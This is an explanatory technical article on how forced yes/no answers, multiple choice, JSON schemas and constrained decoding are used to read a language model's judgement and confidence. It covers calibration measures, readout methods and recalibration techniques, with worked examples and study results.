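# Forced choices and structured outputs as a way to read a language model's judgement: confidence, consistency and logical soundness

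## What is a forced answer, and what would make it reliable?

A forced answer is a reply a language model must give in a form someone else has chosen: "yes" or "no", one option from a list, or a small record with named fields that a program can read. Developers use these answers to flag claims, sort documents and trigger actions, and researchers use them to score models on tests. The answer often comes with a probability, and people treat the answer as the model's judgement and the probability as its confidence. But a reply in the right form may still be wrong, and even when it is right, the stated confidence may mean little.

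Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software running the model then either picks the most probable token or draws one at random in proportion to the probabilities, which is called sampling. It adds that token to the text and repeats. Suppose a question ends in "Answer yes or no", and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.62, "no" 0.30, and other tokens, such as "Partly", the remaining 0.08. Software that picks the most probable token always prints "yes", while software that samples prints "yes" in about 62 runs out of 100. A reader who sees only the printed word cannot tell this "yes" from one with a probability of 0.99.

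### One question in four forms

Suppose an inspection report covers 100 valves. Ninety-seven held full pressure, and the inspectors ran out of time before testing the last three. A model is given the claim that every valve in the batch held full pressure and has to answer the question "Does this report support the claim?"

| Form of the question | What the model might return |
|---|---|
| Open text | Only in part. 97 valves held full pressure, but nobody tested the other three. |
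| Forced yes/no | No |
| JSON object with an answer field and a confidence field | `{"answer": "no", "confidence": 0.8}` |
| Function call | `record_verdict(claim_id=12, supported=false)` |

JSON is a plain-text format for labelled data. To get the third form, a developer writes a schema, a machine-readable description that restricts `answer` to "yes" or "no" and `confidence` to a number from 0 to 1. In the fourth form, the model writes a function's name and arguments, and other software executes the function, so the answer changes a database without anyone reading it first. The open reply includes a reason and the words "only in part", which the other three forms have no room for. The 0.8 in the JSON object is also text that the model wrote token by token, and it need not match the probability the model gave to "no" as the next token.

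The difference between an open and a forced question can be one line of instructions. The forced prompt in *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) reads "Return exactly one token corresponding to one of the option labels shown above", and the open one reads "Answer in one short sentence." A model may not follow such an instruction, so developers who want to guarantee the format use constrained decoding, which sets the probability of every token that would break the format to zero.

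### Why people force answers

The oldest reason for forcing an answer is that it is easy to score. Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber (2025), in *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?*, trace multiple choice back to the Kansas Silent Reading Test of 1914 and its later spread to grading machines. Language-model testing then adopted the format. By their count, multiple choice made up 32% of the tasks in the benchmark suite HELM, 71% of those in OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 79% of those on the Open LLM leaderboard. By contrast, they estimate that only 7.2% of queries in a collection of shared ChatGPT conversations asked the model to evaluate or compare anything. They also point out that picking an answer and producing one are separate skills, so a good score on the first is weak evidence about the second.

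Software can also act on a forced answer directly. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) describes pipelines that use a threshold on the probability of "yes" to decide whether to flag a claim, or a rule about expected costs to decide whether to call in a human. Suppose a human check costs 1 unit and letting an unsupported claim through costs 10. If the model gives a probability *p* that the claim is unsupported, letting it through has an expected cost of 10*p*, so a check is worthwhile when *p* exceeds 0.1. A model that gives 0.05 and a model that gives 0.15 would both answer "supported", but the pipeline would let the claim through in the first case and call in a human in the second.

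Models that can write freely also often decline to take a side on questions of value or advice. *GYROval* (2026) recounts an early spot check on GPT-4, for a benchmark of cultural values, in which five of six free-text replies were balanced. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) saw the same tendency when they gave 25 models about 2,300 everyday dilemmas, so they told the models to commit to one course of action. They let the models write freely and had another model sort the replies, which shows that a researcher can force a commitment without forcing the format. As a side effect of the commitment, the replies gave little sign of which cases were close. On dilemmas that split the human annotators evenly, an average of more than 91% of a model's 20 sampled replies recommended the same action.

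Forcing a choice reduces evasion but doesn't eliminate it. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Opus refused a forced choice in 74 of 720 draws when the researchers called it directly. Some replies included the objection that a single letter would distort a judgement that depends on the situation. Opus never refused when the researchers used Anthropic's subscription command-line tool, and three other Anthropic models never refused in either case. When the researchers added a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question) like those used for software agents, Opus made the choice, but its overall pattern of answers also shifted. We therefore can't assume that the prompt merely revealed answers that the refusals had hidden.

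### The origin in psychophysics

The term "forced choice" comes from psychophysics, the experimental study of perception. In a yes-no experiment, the observer reports whether a faint light appeared, and a cautious observer will answer "no" to lights that he or she could detect. To separate what people perceive from their readiness to say "yes", experimenters used a two-alternative task, in which the light always appears in one of two places or time intervals and the observer has to pick which. Tanner and Swets (1954), in *A decision-making theory of visual detection*, worked out what data to expect from both designs. One drawback of the two-alternative design is that half of all guesses are right. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, adds that the common description of the design as "bias-free" is overstated, because observers often favour one interval over the other.

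A yes/no question to a language model corresponds to the yes-no experiment, so the answer depends partly on how readily the model says "yes". *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) shows how much this can distort a score. In a memory test, one participant recognises 84% of the faces she has seen and wrongly accepts 16% of the new ones. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but accepts 50% of the new ones. The first scores 84% correct and the second 74%, yet under the standard model of noisy evidence their memories are equally good, and the second participant needs less evidence before saying "yes". Two language models could differ in accuracy for the same reason. Offering options A and B removes the word "yes", but a model may still prefer whichever option comes first, much as people can prefer one interval.

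### Five separate properties

An answer is well-formed if it fits the schema. The answer "No, and I am about 80% sure" may be correct, carefully reasoned and suitably confident, but a program that expects a JSON object will still reject it.

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right, and it can be low even when nothing else is wrong. Suppose a report gives only the total, 60 passes among 100 valves, and a model has to answer whether each valve passed. It answers "yes" each time with a confidence of 0.6. Forty of the answers are wrong, even though the confidence matches the share of passes, the probabilities are consistent with each other, and the inference that a pass is likelier than a failure is sound.

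Calibration is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often its answers are right. A model that gets 95 out of 100 answers right and gives each a probability of 0.6 is accurate but badly calibrated, because it is underconfident. A pipeline that uses those probabilities to decide which answers need human review will send far too many to reviewers.

A model's answers are coherent if the probabilities it gives for related questions about the same case obey the rules of probability. Li and colleagues give the example of a model that puts the chance that a claim is supported at 0.7 and the chance that it is unsupported at 0.6, although the two should sum to 1. A model can be calibrated on both questions and still be incoherent. For example, a model might judge 200 claims. It puts the chance of "supported" at 0.7 for the first 100, and the evidence supports 70 of them. It puts that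 chance at 0.1 for the other 100, and the evidence supports 10. When asked for the chance that each claim is unsupported, it answers 0.6 for all 200, and 120 of them (30 plus 90) are unsupported. Both sets of probabilities match the frequencies exactly, yet the two probabilities for any one claim sum to either 1.3 or 0.7.

Logical soundness concerns whether the answer follows from the evidence. Suppose every valve from the Leeds plant passed inspection, and valve 12 passed. A model concludes, correctly, that valve 12 came from Leeds. Its confidence may be reasonable, but the conclusion does not follow from the evidence, because valves from other plants may also have passed.

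The word "valid" has two meanings here. Programmers call a JSON object valid when it fits its schema. Logicians call an argument valid when its conclusion must be true if its premises are, and sound when it is valid and its premises are true. "Every Leeds valve passed; valve 12 is from Leeds; therefore valve 12 passed" is valid, but it is unsound if any Leeds valve failed. A model could write the faulty argument about where valve 12 came from into a JSON object that fits its schema. It is safer to call such an object "well-formed" and keep "valid" for logic.

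These properties also differ in what it takes to check them. A program can check the form of a single answer using only the schema. Checking accuracy requires an answer key, and checking calibration requires a key and many answers, since one wrong answer given with 0.9 confidence shows very little. Coherence can be checked without a key by comparing the answers to several related questions, while checking soundness requires examining the evidence and the reasons. Form is by far the easiest to check, which is probably why people so easily mistake an answer that parses for a good one.

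### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. An evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers there, and averages the gaps, with more weight on fuller bins:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(b)-\mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers, $n_b$ the number in bin $b$, $\mathrm{acc}(b)$ the share of answers in that bin that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ their mean confidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), for example, uses ten bins of equal width. If ten answers each have a confidence of 0.9 and seven are right, all ten fall into one bin with a mean confidence of 0.9 and an accuracy of 0.7, so the ECE is 0.2.

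The Brier score does without bins. It is the mean squared distance between the confidence $c_i$ and the outcome $y_i$, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i-y_i)^2$$

In the same example, each of the seven right answers contributes $0.1^2=0.01$ and each of the three wrong ones $0.9^2=0.81$. The total is 2.5, so the Brier score, which is the average over the ten answers, is 0.25. Lower is better. If the model had stated 0.7 for every answer, the ECE would have been 0 and the Brier score 0.21. For a constant confidence $q$ and an accuracy $p$, the Brier score equals $(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$, which in the example is 0.04 plus 0.21. The model can remove the first term by stating its true accuracy as its confidence. To reduce the second, it has to become more accurate or give its right answers more confidence than its wrong ones.

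Both measures can mislead. ECE depends on where the bins are divided. Suppose five of the ten answers had a confidence of 0.85 and were all right, and the other five had 0.95 and only two were right. One bin from 0.8 to 1 gives an ECE of 0.2 again, but two bins divided at 0.9 give 0.35. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that ECE can also make an accurate model look better than it is. A model that is right 97% of the time and always states a confidence of 0.99 has an ECE of 0.02, but its confidence never singles out an error. The Brier score combines accuracy and calibration in one number, so a better score may come from either.

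A third measure, the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, compared the three measures in a simulation with 100,000 questions of varying difficulty and ten answers to each. A method that always returned 0.5 had an ECE of 0.00, a Brier score of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.50, so it was perfectly calibrated but useless for finding errors. Another method returned the chance of a right answer to each question, so right and wrong answers to the same question got the same confidence. It still reached an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83.

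## How is a confidence read off a forced answer?

ECE, the Brier score and AUROC are all calculated from a confidence. A readout is the procedure that turns a model's response into that confidence, expressed as a probability. Common readouts use the probability of the answer token, the probability of "true" when the model judges its own answer, a number the model writes, or the share of repeated runs that agree. They can give very different results for the same question.

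### First-token probability and answer mass

A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If $u_k$ is the logit of token $k$ and the vocabulary has $K$ tokens, then

$$P(k)=\frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{u_j}}$$

Several tokens can mean the same answer, such as "yes", "Yes" and "yes" with a space in front. A careful readout adds up all the forms of "yes" to get $p_{\text{yes}}$ and all the forms of "no" to get $p_{\text{no}}$. The sum of the two is the answer mass $M$, and most readouts divide by it so that the two answers sum to one:

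$$M=p_{\text{yes}}+p_{\text{no}},\qquad q_{\text{yes}}=\frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{M}$$

Suppose the next token is a form of "yes" with probability 0.36, a form of "no" with probability 0.18, and something else, such as the start of a refusal, with probability 0.46. The answer mass is 0.54, and rescaling gives 0.36/0.54, or 67% "yes". On another question the model might give 0.66 to "yes", 0.33 to "no" and 0.01 to everything else. Rescaling again gives 67%, although this time the model was almost certain to answer in the requested form.

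Rescaling in effect assumes that the missing 0.46 would also split two to one. If the model could write freely, the chance that its reply amounted to "yes" could be anywhere from 0.36, if none of the other openings led to "yes", to 0.82, if all of them did. A pipeline that acts when "yes" exceeds 0.5 would act if given the rescaled figure but not if given the original. Developers who store only the rescaled figure can't find such cases afterwards, so the answer mass is worth storing too.

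Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, compared a softmax over the whole vocabulary with one over the "Yes" and "No" logits alone. With one token for each answer, the two-way version is the same as rescaling, and it depends only on the difference between two logits:

$$q_{\text{yes}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_{\text{yes}}-u_{\text{no}})}}$$

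A difference of 0.69 gives 67% whatever the other logits are, so a likely refusal leaves no trace in the result.

The allowed answers can also be letters. In *From Atomic Evidence to Logical Composition*, Junias and Pacheco (2026) put two opposing statements into one prompt, for example (A) that chalk is something you would use to write on a whiteboard and (B) that it is not. They rescaled the probabilities of "A" and "B" as above. They describe the result as the model's relative preference between the statements, which has to be calibrated before anyone can treat it as the probability of being right. The method also needs access to token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces do not provide.

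### Asking the model whether its answer is true

First-token probability suits answers that come from a short list. To get a confidence for an open answer, such as a name or a date, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had the model answer first and then judge its answer. The second prompt contains the question $q$ and the proposed answer $a$, and the readout is the probability of "True":

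$$P(\text{True})=P(\text{``True''}\mid q,a)$$

Asking a model whether its own proposed answer is true turns an open question into a forced binary choice. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, a paper from Anthropic, reports encouraging calibration with this method across a range of tasks. The judgements improved when the model was shown many of its own sampled answers before judging one of them. The researchers also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer, without showing it a proposed answer. This ability carried over partly to new kinds of question, but the probabilities were poorly calibrated there.

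P(True) is itself a first-token probability, so it has an answer mass too, and a model that readily answers "True" will inflate it. One remedy is to put the opposite statement to the model in a separate prompt. If $r^+$ is the probability of "True" for a statement and $r^-$ the probability of "True" for its negation, Junias and Pacheco use

$$s^+=\frac{r^+}{r^++r^-}$$

Suppose a model gives 0.9 to a statement and 0.6 to its negation. The two numbers sum to 1.5 instead of 1, which shows that the model leans towards "True". The formula divides 0.9 by 1.5 and returns 0.6, which hides this lean. A model that gave 0.3 and 0.2 would also end up with 0.6.

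### The self-check as a function call

Developers who cannot see token probabilities often turn the self-check into a structured output. *Determine Uncertainty of Reasoning Chain*, a guide for the Python library Instructor, does this with a schema of two fields, `chain_of_thought` for text and `is_valid_answer` for true or false. The developer sends the question and the proposed answer, and the model writes its reasoning first so that the verdict can draw on it.

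The call returns `true` or `false`, without a probability. In the guide's example, the question is who the third president of the United States was, and the proposed "answer" is a brainstormed list that includes James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson and George Washington. In its reasoning, the model picks Jefferson and rejects Monroe and Washington, but it still returns `true`. A program that reads only the verdict would treat the list as correct. The guide presents the function call as a substitute for a trained output layer, a comparison that fits P(IK) better than P(True), because P(True) needs no such layer.

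If the interface does give token probabilities, a developer could read off the probability of `true` in the second field. That number depends on the reasoning $r$ that the model has just written. The overall probability of a "true" verdict is an average over all the reasoning the model might have written:

$$P(\text{true}\mid q,a)=\sum_{r}P(r\mid q,a)\,P(\text{true}\mid q,a,r)$$

Suppose a model follows one line of reasoning 70% of the time and then gives `true` a probability of 0.99. The other 30% of the time, it follows a different line and gives `true` a probability of 0.02. The overall probability of `true` is about 0.70, but any single call gives either 0.99 or 0.02, so the developer has to repeat the call to see how often the verdict changes. A later section covers the further problems with calls that have several arguments, any of which may be wrong.

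### Confidence that the model writes down

Verbalized confidence is the easiest measure to obtain, and it doesn't require access to token probabilities. The model is prompted to state its confidence as a number, either as text or in a JSON field, and software divides that number by the highest value on the scale.

The wording and scale vary widely. Junias and Pacheco asked for a number from 0 to 10 for a statement and, in a separate call, for its negation, then normalised the two numbers. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had a model compare two chatbot responses, A and B, and give the probability, from 0 to 1, that A was better. In another version, the model picked a response and rated its confidence from 1 to 5.

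Models tend to use only some of the values on the scale they are given. When Landesberg had GPT-5 score single responses from 0 to 100, it used about 20 different values, and 66.5% of the comparisons between similar responses to the same prompt were ties. The ranges that models write can also be too narrow. The judge's 95% confidence intervals contained the reference score only 74% of the time, although its intervals tended to be wider in the cases where a better judge would have helped most.

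A more elaborate request may make the model's estimate worse. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested models from 2026 on problems where Bayes' rule gives the correct probability. For example, if 1% of people have a condition, and a test catches 90% of cases but also flags 10% of healthy people, then a person who tests positive has the condition with probability 0.009/(0.009 + 0.099), or 8.3%. Some prompts asked for one estimate. Others asked for five, with or without a weight for each, and software averaged them.

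Asking for the weights raised the mean error on these problems by 2.75 percentage points. But when Jhang compared the weighted and plain averages within replies that already had weights, the error differed by only about 0.05 points. The increase therefore came almost entirely from the request, which changed the estimates themselves, rather than from the averaging. With a smaller response scale, fewer replies repeated a percentage from the prompt, but the estimates were further from the right value.

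### Agreement over repeated samples

The last readout is a count. The developer runs the same prompt $N$ times and records how often the reply $g_n$ equals the answer $a$:

$$c(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[g_n=a]$$

When the reply is a single token, the share of runs that give it is only a noisy estimate of its probability. For a true probability of 0.67, the standard error is about 0.21 with five runs and 0.05 with a hundred. Junias and Pacheco used five runs, so their confidence could only be a multiple of 0.2. They also sampled at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a value below 1 makes likely tokens more likely. At 0.7, odds of 2 to 1 become 2.7 to 1, so a "yes" that had 67% of the probability on the two answers would appear in 73% of the usable replies.

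Repeating a question is more informative when the model reasons before it answers, because its reasoning may differ each time. Repetition also helps when scores are coarse. On 500 prompts with four candidate responses each, Landesberg had a judge model score every response five times and averaged the scores. Ties for first place fell from 99% of prompts to 29%, and the judge's accuracy rose from 48.4% to 51.4%. In a simulation on the same data, repeating the scoring only when scores were close gave 51.0% accuracy with an average of 7.7 model calls per prompt instead of 20.

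When replies are counted, answer mass is the share that are usable. In the example from the start of this section, about 36 of 100 replies would begin with "yes", 18 with "no" and 46 with something else. A developer who drops the 46 gets 67% for "yes" again. A high count for one answer may also mean only that the model makes the same mistake every time. Taubenfeld and colleagues found similarly unanimous replies to dilemmas that divided people.

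### When the first token and the text disagreed

First-token probability describes the model's answer only if the reply begins with the answer. Chat models often began with "Sure!" or a refusal instead, so researchers who picked the answer letter with the highest first-token probability recorded a choice that the model did not make in its reply.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measured how often the first-token choice differed from the option chosen in the text, using six open models from 2023 and early 2024. The models answered 414 survey questions on public issues, each with its options in ten orders, and a trained classifier identified the option chosen in the text. The two choices differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and 13.3% for the largest. Refusals explained much of the difference, but not all of it. Stricter instructions usually reduced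 the mismatch without removing it.

A sample answer in the prompt could make the first token more biased. When the prompt contained a dummy question with the line "Answer: C", the first token of the largest Llama 2 model favoured "C" about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt told the model to start with a letter. With the dummy question, the model's written answers were spread much more evenly over the options than its first tokens were.

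In the follow-up, *Look at the Text*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used MMLU, a benchmark of four-option questions in 57 subjects, and instructed the models to answer with only a single letter.

| Model | Accuracy by first token (%) | Accuracy by text (%) | Mismatch (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 30.2 | 50.8 | 56.8 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 34.9 | 43.1 | 51.4 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 40.2 | 47.6 | 35.3 |
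| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.2 | 53.2 | 53.6 | 10.2 |

Gemma lost 20 points because of the readout alone. Llama 2 7B lost only 8 points, although its two readouts disagreed on half the questions. In many of those cases, either both answers must have been wrong, or the first token must have been right and the text wrong. Part of the problem was that the letter often wasn't the first token. Gemma usually began with "Answer:", so its letter was the third token, and Llama 2 began with a space, so its letter was the second. When the researchers reordered the options or added typing errors, reading the letter at the right position made the choices slightly more stable, but the text answers were still more stable. For Mistral, which mostly began with the letter, the two readouts were about equally stable.

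The text is not always the better source, either. Wang, Ma and colleagues found that Llama 2 7B refused every MMLU question on moral scenarios, so it scored zero by text, while the first-token readout still produced an answer each time.

These rates come from old models. In Junias and Pacheco's experiments with the somewhat newer Llama 3.1 8B, every first-token answer was usable, and letters parsed from generated text did slightly worse overall. A developer can still check a model easily by letting it write out a few hundred replies and counting how often the text contradicts the first token.

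### Stated confidence against token confidence

Early evidence favoured asking chat models to state their confidence over using their token probabilities. Pretrained models' token probabilities had been well calibrated, but some studies found that they became less so after further training on human feedback. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude on three question sets covering trivia, science and common misconceptions. The models' stated confidences were typically better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with about half the expected calibration error.

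Two 2026 comparisons of stated and token probabilities reached opposite results. Landesberg obtained a probability that response A was better for each of 490 pairs of chatbot responses, then sorted the probabilities into five bins. The mean gap between the probability and the share of pairs that A won was 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities. In the top bin, token probabilities averaged 0.98, but A won only 61% of the pairs.

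The average gives every bin the same weight, however many probabilities it contains. Most of the token probabilities lay below 0.2 or above 0.8, where the gaps were 0.29 and 0.37, so weighting the bins by size would probably have raised the error above 0.27. Stated probabilities also had faults, since A won 53% of the pairs with a mean stated probability of 0.43 but only 46% of those with a mean of 0.69. Landesberg suggests that asking for a probability forces the model to deliberate. But the prompt required a single number with no explanation, so the model had no room to deliberate in writing, and the cause remains unclear.

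Junias and Pacheco found the opposite ranking on questions whose options combine two answers with AND, OR or NEITHER/NOR, such as "a marker AND chalk" for writing on a whiteboard. They split the options into single answers and obtained a confidence for each. An optimiser then labelled each answer true or false, choosing the labels with the highest total confidence that made exactly one option hold. They scored the chosen options by macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each answer class and averages the results. The table shows the scores for a small and a large Llama model on a commonsense benchmark and a reading benchmark.

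| Readout | 8B, commonsense | 8B, reading | 70B, commonsense | 70B, reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A/B token probability, both statements in one prompt | 75.8 | 72.2 | 77.8 | 81.4 |
| Probability of "True", separate prompts | 73.9 | 66.8 | 78.2 | 84.0 |
| Agreement over five samples | 71.7 | 66.9 | 75.0 | 76.3 |
| Stated confidence, separate prompts | 53.5 | 48.0 | 72.4 | 78.6 |

The most important difference between the two studies is probably that Landesberg measured how well probabilities matched frequencies, while the optimiser mainly needs confidences that are higher for true answers than for false ones. Token probabilities can be far too extreme and still rank answers in roughly the right order. The results of Junias and Pacheco are consistent with this. Their raw token scores were overconfident, but correcting them raised macro-F1 only from 75.8 to 77.0 on the commonsense benchmark.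 Conversely, the method that always returned 0.5 in the simulation by Xia and colleagues was perfectly calibrated, but it would not help the optimiser tell true answers from false ones.

The form of the question also differed. Landesberg asked for the probability in a single prompt that showed both responses. Junias and Pacheco had the model rate each statement in a separate prompt, on a scale with only eleven values, so a model that wrote 8 for both a statement and its negation gave no evidence of which it thought more likely. The separate prompts can't explain much of the gap on the small model, because the "True" readout also used separate prompts and still beat stated confidence by about 20 points. The coarse scale may explain more of it.

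Model size clearly matters. Stated confidence scored 22 to 24 points below the A/B readout on the 8B model but only 3 to 5 points below it on the 70B model, where stated confidence also beat agreement across samples on the reading benchmark. Small models seem to lack the ability to state a sensible number. The tasks differ as well. Choosing the better of two chat responses is partly a matter of taste, so probabilities near 0 or 1 will often be wrong, whereas the text of a passage is usually enough to determine whether a label applies to it.

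Both results may therefore be right. Separating these explanations would require testing both readouts on the same questions and models, and scoring them for calibration and ranking. The outcome might still depend on the wording, since two readouts from one model can err in opposite directions when a question is negated.

We also can't compare calibration errors across studies as if they were properties of the readout, because they depend on how hard the questions are. Chhikara (2025), in *Mind the Confidence Gap*, gave older models short factual questions, first without answer options and then with four options, one of which was always right. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 35% to 73%, and its calibration error fell from 0.450 to 0.037. A model with the same accuracy but a constant confidence of 77% would show nearly the same fall, from 0.42 to 0.04. The improvement may only mean that the questions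 became easy enough for accuracy to match confidence.

### Recalibration on labelled answers

If a readout is too high or too low in a regular way, a developer can correct it using questions with known answers. The simplest correction is temperature scaling, which divides every logit by a number $\tau$:

$$P_\tau(k)=\frac{e^{u_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

The developer chooses the $\tau$ that minimises the cross-entropy on the labelled questions, a penalty that grows quickly when the right answer gets a low probability. For a two-way choice with $\tau=3$, a confidence of 0.98 becomes 0.79 and one of 0.60 becomes 0.53. Applying a high temperature over the whole vocabulary also moves probability to thousands of irrelevant tokens, which changes the answer mass.

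With two options, temperature scaling always leaves a confidence of 0.5 unchanged, so it cannot correct a model that answers "yes" too readily. Platt scaling adds a shift by replacing the log-odds of the confidence, $\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, with $a\ln\frac{q}{1-q}+b$, and fits both $a$ and $b$ to the labels. With $a=1$ and $b=-1$, a confidence of 0.67 in "yes" becomes 0.42, so the answer changes to "no". On the reading benchmark of Junias and Pacheco, Platt scaling lowered the Brier score for single answers from 0.190 to 0.149. Isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function instead of a curve of fixed form, lowered it to 0.148.

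Venn–Abers prediction, which Vovk and Petej introduced in *Venn-Abers Predictors* (2012), builds on isotonic regression and also shows how firmly the labelled data support the result. For each new question, the software adds the new score to the labelled set with the label "no", fits the step function and reads off the probability of "yes", $p_0$. It then repeats the fit with the label "yes" to get $p_1$. Giovannotti and Gammerman combine the two into one estimate:

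$$p=\frac{p_1}{1-p_0+p_1}$$

Suppose three labelled questions had the same score as the new one, two of them with the answer "yes", and neighbouring scores do not affect the fit. Counting the new question as a "no" gives 2/4, or 0.50, and counting it as a "yes" gives 3/4, or 0.75. The combined estimate is 0.60. With 300 such questions, 200 of them "yes", the pair would be 0.664 and 0.668. *Calibration of Natural Language Understanding Models with Venn–ABERS Predictors* (2022) explains that a wide gap means the probability itself is uncertain, which an ordinary confidence value cannot show.

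Giovannotti and Gammerman give the example of a question asking whether New Balance and Nike are the same company. The pair was 0.00 and 0.04, for a combined estimate of 0.038. For a question asking whether the band System of a Down has two singers, the pair was 0.493 and 0.507, for a combined estimate of 0.5. The narrow gap in the second pair means that the labelled data firmly support even odds.

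In tests with Llama 2 7B on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, Giovannotti and Gammerman found that Venn–Abers outperformed temperature scaling and that the Venn–Abers results did not depend on the temperature. We should expect the second finding for a two-way softmax, because changing the temperature keeps the scores in the same order, and the isotonic regression in Venn–Abers uses only that order.

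Venn–Abers produces two probabilities, and the one fitted with the true label is mathematically guaranteed to be perfectly calibrated. Nobody knows in advance which one that is, so the guarantee is most useful when the two are close together. It also requires the labelled questions and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. A new prompt, model version or kind of document can break that condition. The guarantee also applies only on average, so the probabilities may be too high for one type of claim and too low for another.

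No correction of this kind can improve the order of the confidences. Landesberg proves that if $f$ is strictly increasing, the answer with the highest score $s$ also has the highest $f(s)$, and tied answers stay tied. In his tests with five judge models, isotonic correction brought the scores closer to the reference labels overall but left the quality of the selected responses almost unchanged.

Recalibration also cannot restore information that the readout has discarded. The two questions at the start of this section had answer masses of 0.54 and 0.99, but both had a rescaled confidence of 67%. A correction based only on the rescaled confidence must give the same result for both. To treat them differently, a developer has to include the answer mass in the correction.

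Junias and Pacheco used a similar correction with different inputs. It combines each answer's score with its rank and its distance from the other answers to the same question, so it can change the order of the answers. On questions that mix AND, OR and NEITHER/NOR, it raised macro-F1 by 4.9 points on the commonsense benchmark and 11.2 on the reading benchmark, compared with 3.4 and 9.5 for Platt scaling. When Landesberg added response length as an input, however, the judges selected slightly better responses on average but ranked fewer of the untied pairs correctly.

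## What does a schema guarantee, and how does it change the probabilities?

Rescaling probabilities after a developer has read them off doesn't change what the model writes, so it can still produce a refusal or a sentence instead of "yes" or "no". Constrained decoding rescales the probabilities before the software picks each token, so every token has to fit the schema. This controls the form of the answer, but when the answer is longer than one token, it can also change which answer the model gives.

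### The algorithm

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes the method with a small schema, an object whose only field, `value`, must hold a number. The software works as follows:

1. It compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines every text that fits the schema.
2. The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, as usual.
3. A parser, which keeps track of the text so far, returns the tokens that the grammar allows next.
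4. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero, which is called masking, and divides the remaining probabilities by their sum.
5. It picks or samples a token, adds it to the text and returns to step 2 until the object is complete.

The set of allowed tokens changes as the text grows. An opening brace is allowed at the start, but after `{"val` the model has to finish the field name. If $A_t$ is the set of allowed tokens at step $t$, the masked probability of an allowed token $w_t$ is

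$$P_{\text{mask}}(w_t\mid w_{<t})=\frac{P(w_t\mid w_{<t})}{Z_t},\qquad Z_t=\sum_{v\in A_t}P(v\mid w_{<t})$$

The answer mass $Z_t$ is the total probability of the allowed tokens at step $t$ before masking. After masking, their probabilities always sum to one, whether $Z_t$ was 99% or 1%.

Some tools instead compile the schema into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states. An automaton can't match brackets nested to an unlimited depth, but it works just as well for a yes/no field or a flat record. Masking also requires the model's next-token probabilities at every step. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that this ruled out OpenAI's interface at the time. The large providers now run the masking themselves.

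### Prompting and training without a constraint

Asking for JSON in the prompt makes well-formed output likely but not certain. In *ExtractBench*, Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues (2026) asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to fill in a schema from a PDF. In 31 of 210 attempts, the model put a comma after the last item of a list or object, an error that strict JSON parsers reject and that a mask would have prevented.

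Training a model to follow schemas makes it even more likely to do so. On OpenAI's own benchmark of complex schemas, a 2023 version of GPT-4 scored below 40%, and a 2024 model trained for the purpose scored 93%. Adding constrained decoding raised the score to 100%. Training changes the model's probabilities, whereas constrained decoding only limits what the software can pick.

OpenAI also offers an older "JSON mode", which ensures that the output parses as JSON but not that it fits a particular schema. A program that expects a field named `answer` might therefore receive one named `verdict`.

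### What the providers promise

According to OpenAI's current guide, *Structured Outputs*, developers need not worry that the model will omit a required field or invent a value outside the allowed list. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises well-formed JSON with the right types and all required fields, and a "strict" setting extends this to the names and arguments of function calls. Google's *Structured outputs* makes a similar promise for Gemini models and recommends the feature for sorting text into predefined categories.

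None of these promises covers whether a value is right. OpenAI warns that the model may make up values when the input has nothing to do with the schema, because it will still try to fill in the fields. OpenAI also requires developers to mark every field as required, so the model has to return something for each one. To handle missing information, a developer can allow `null` and explain in the prompt when to use it. In the valve example from the first section, a third value such as "not stated" would let the model report within the schema that nobody tested a valve.

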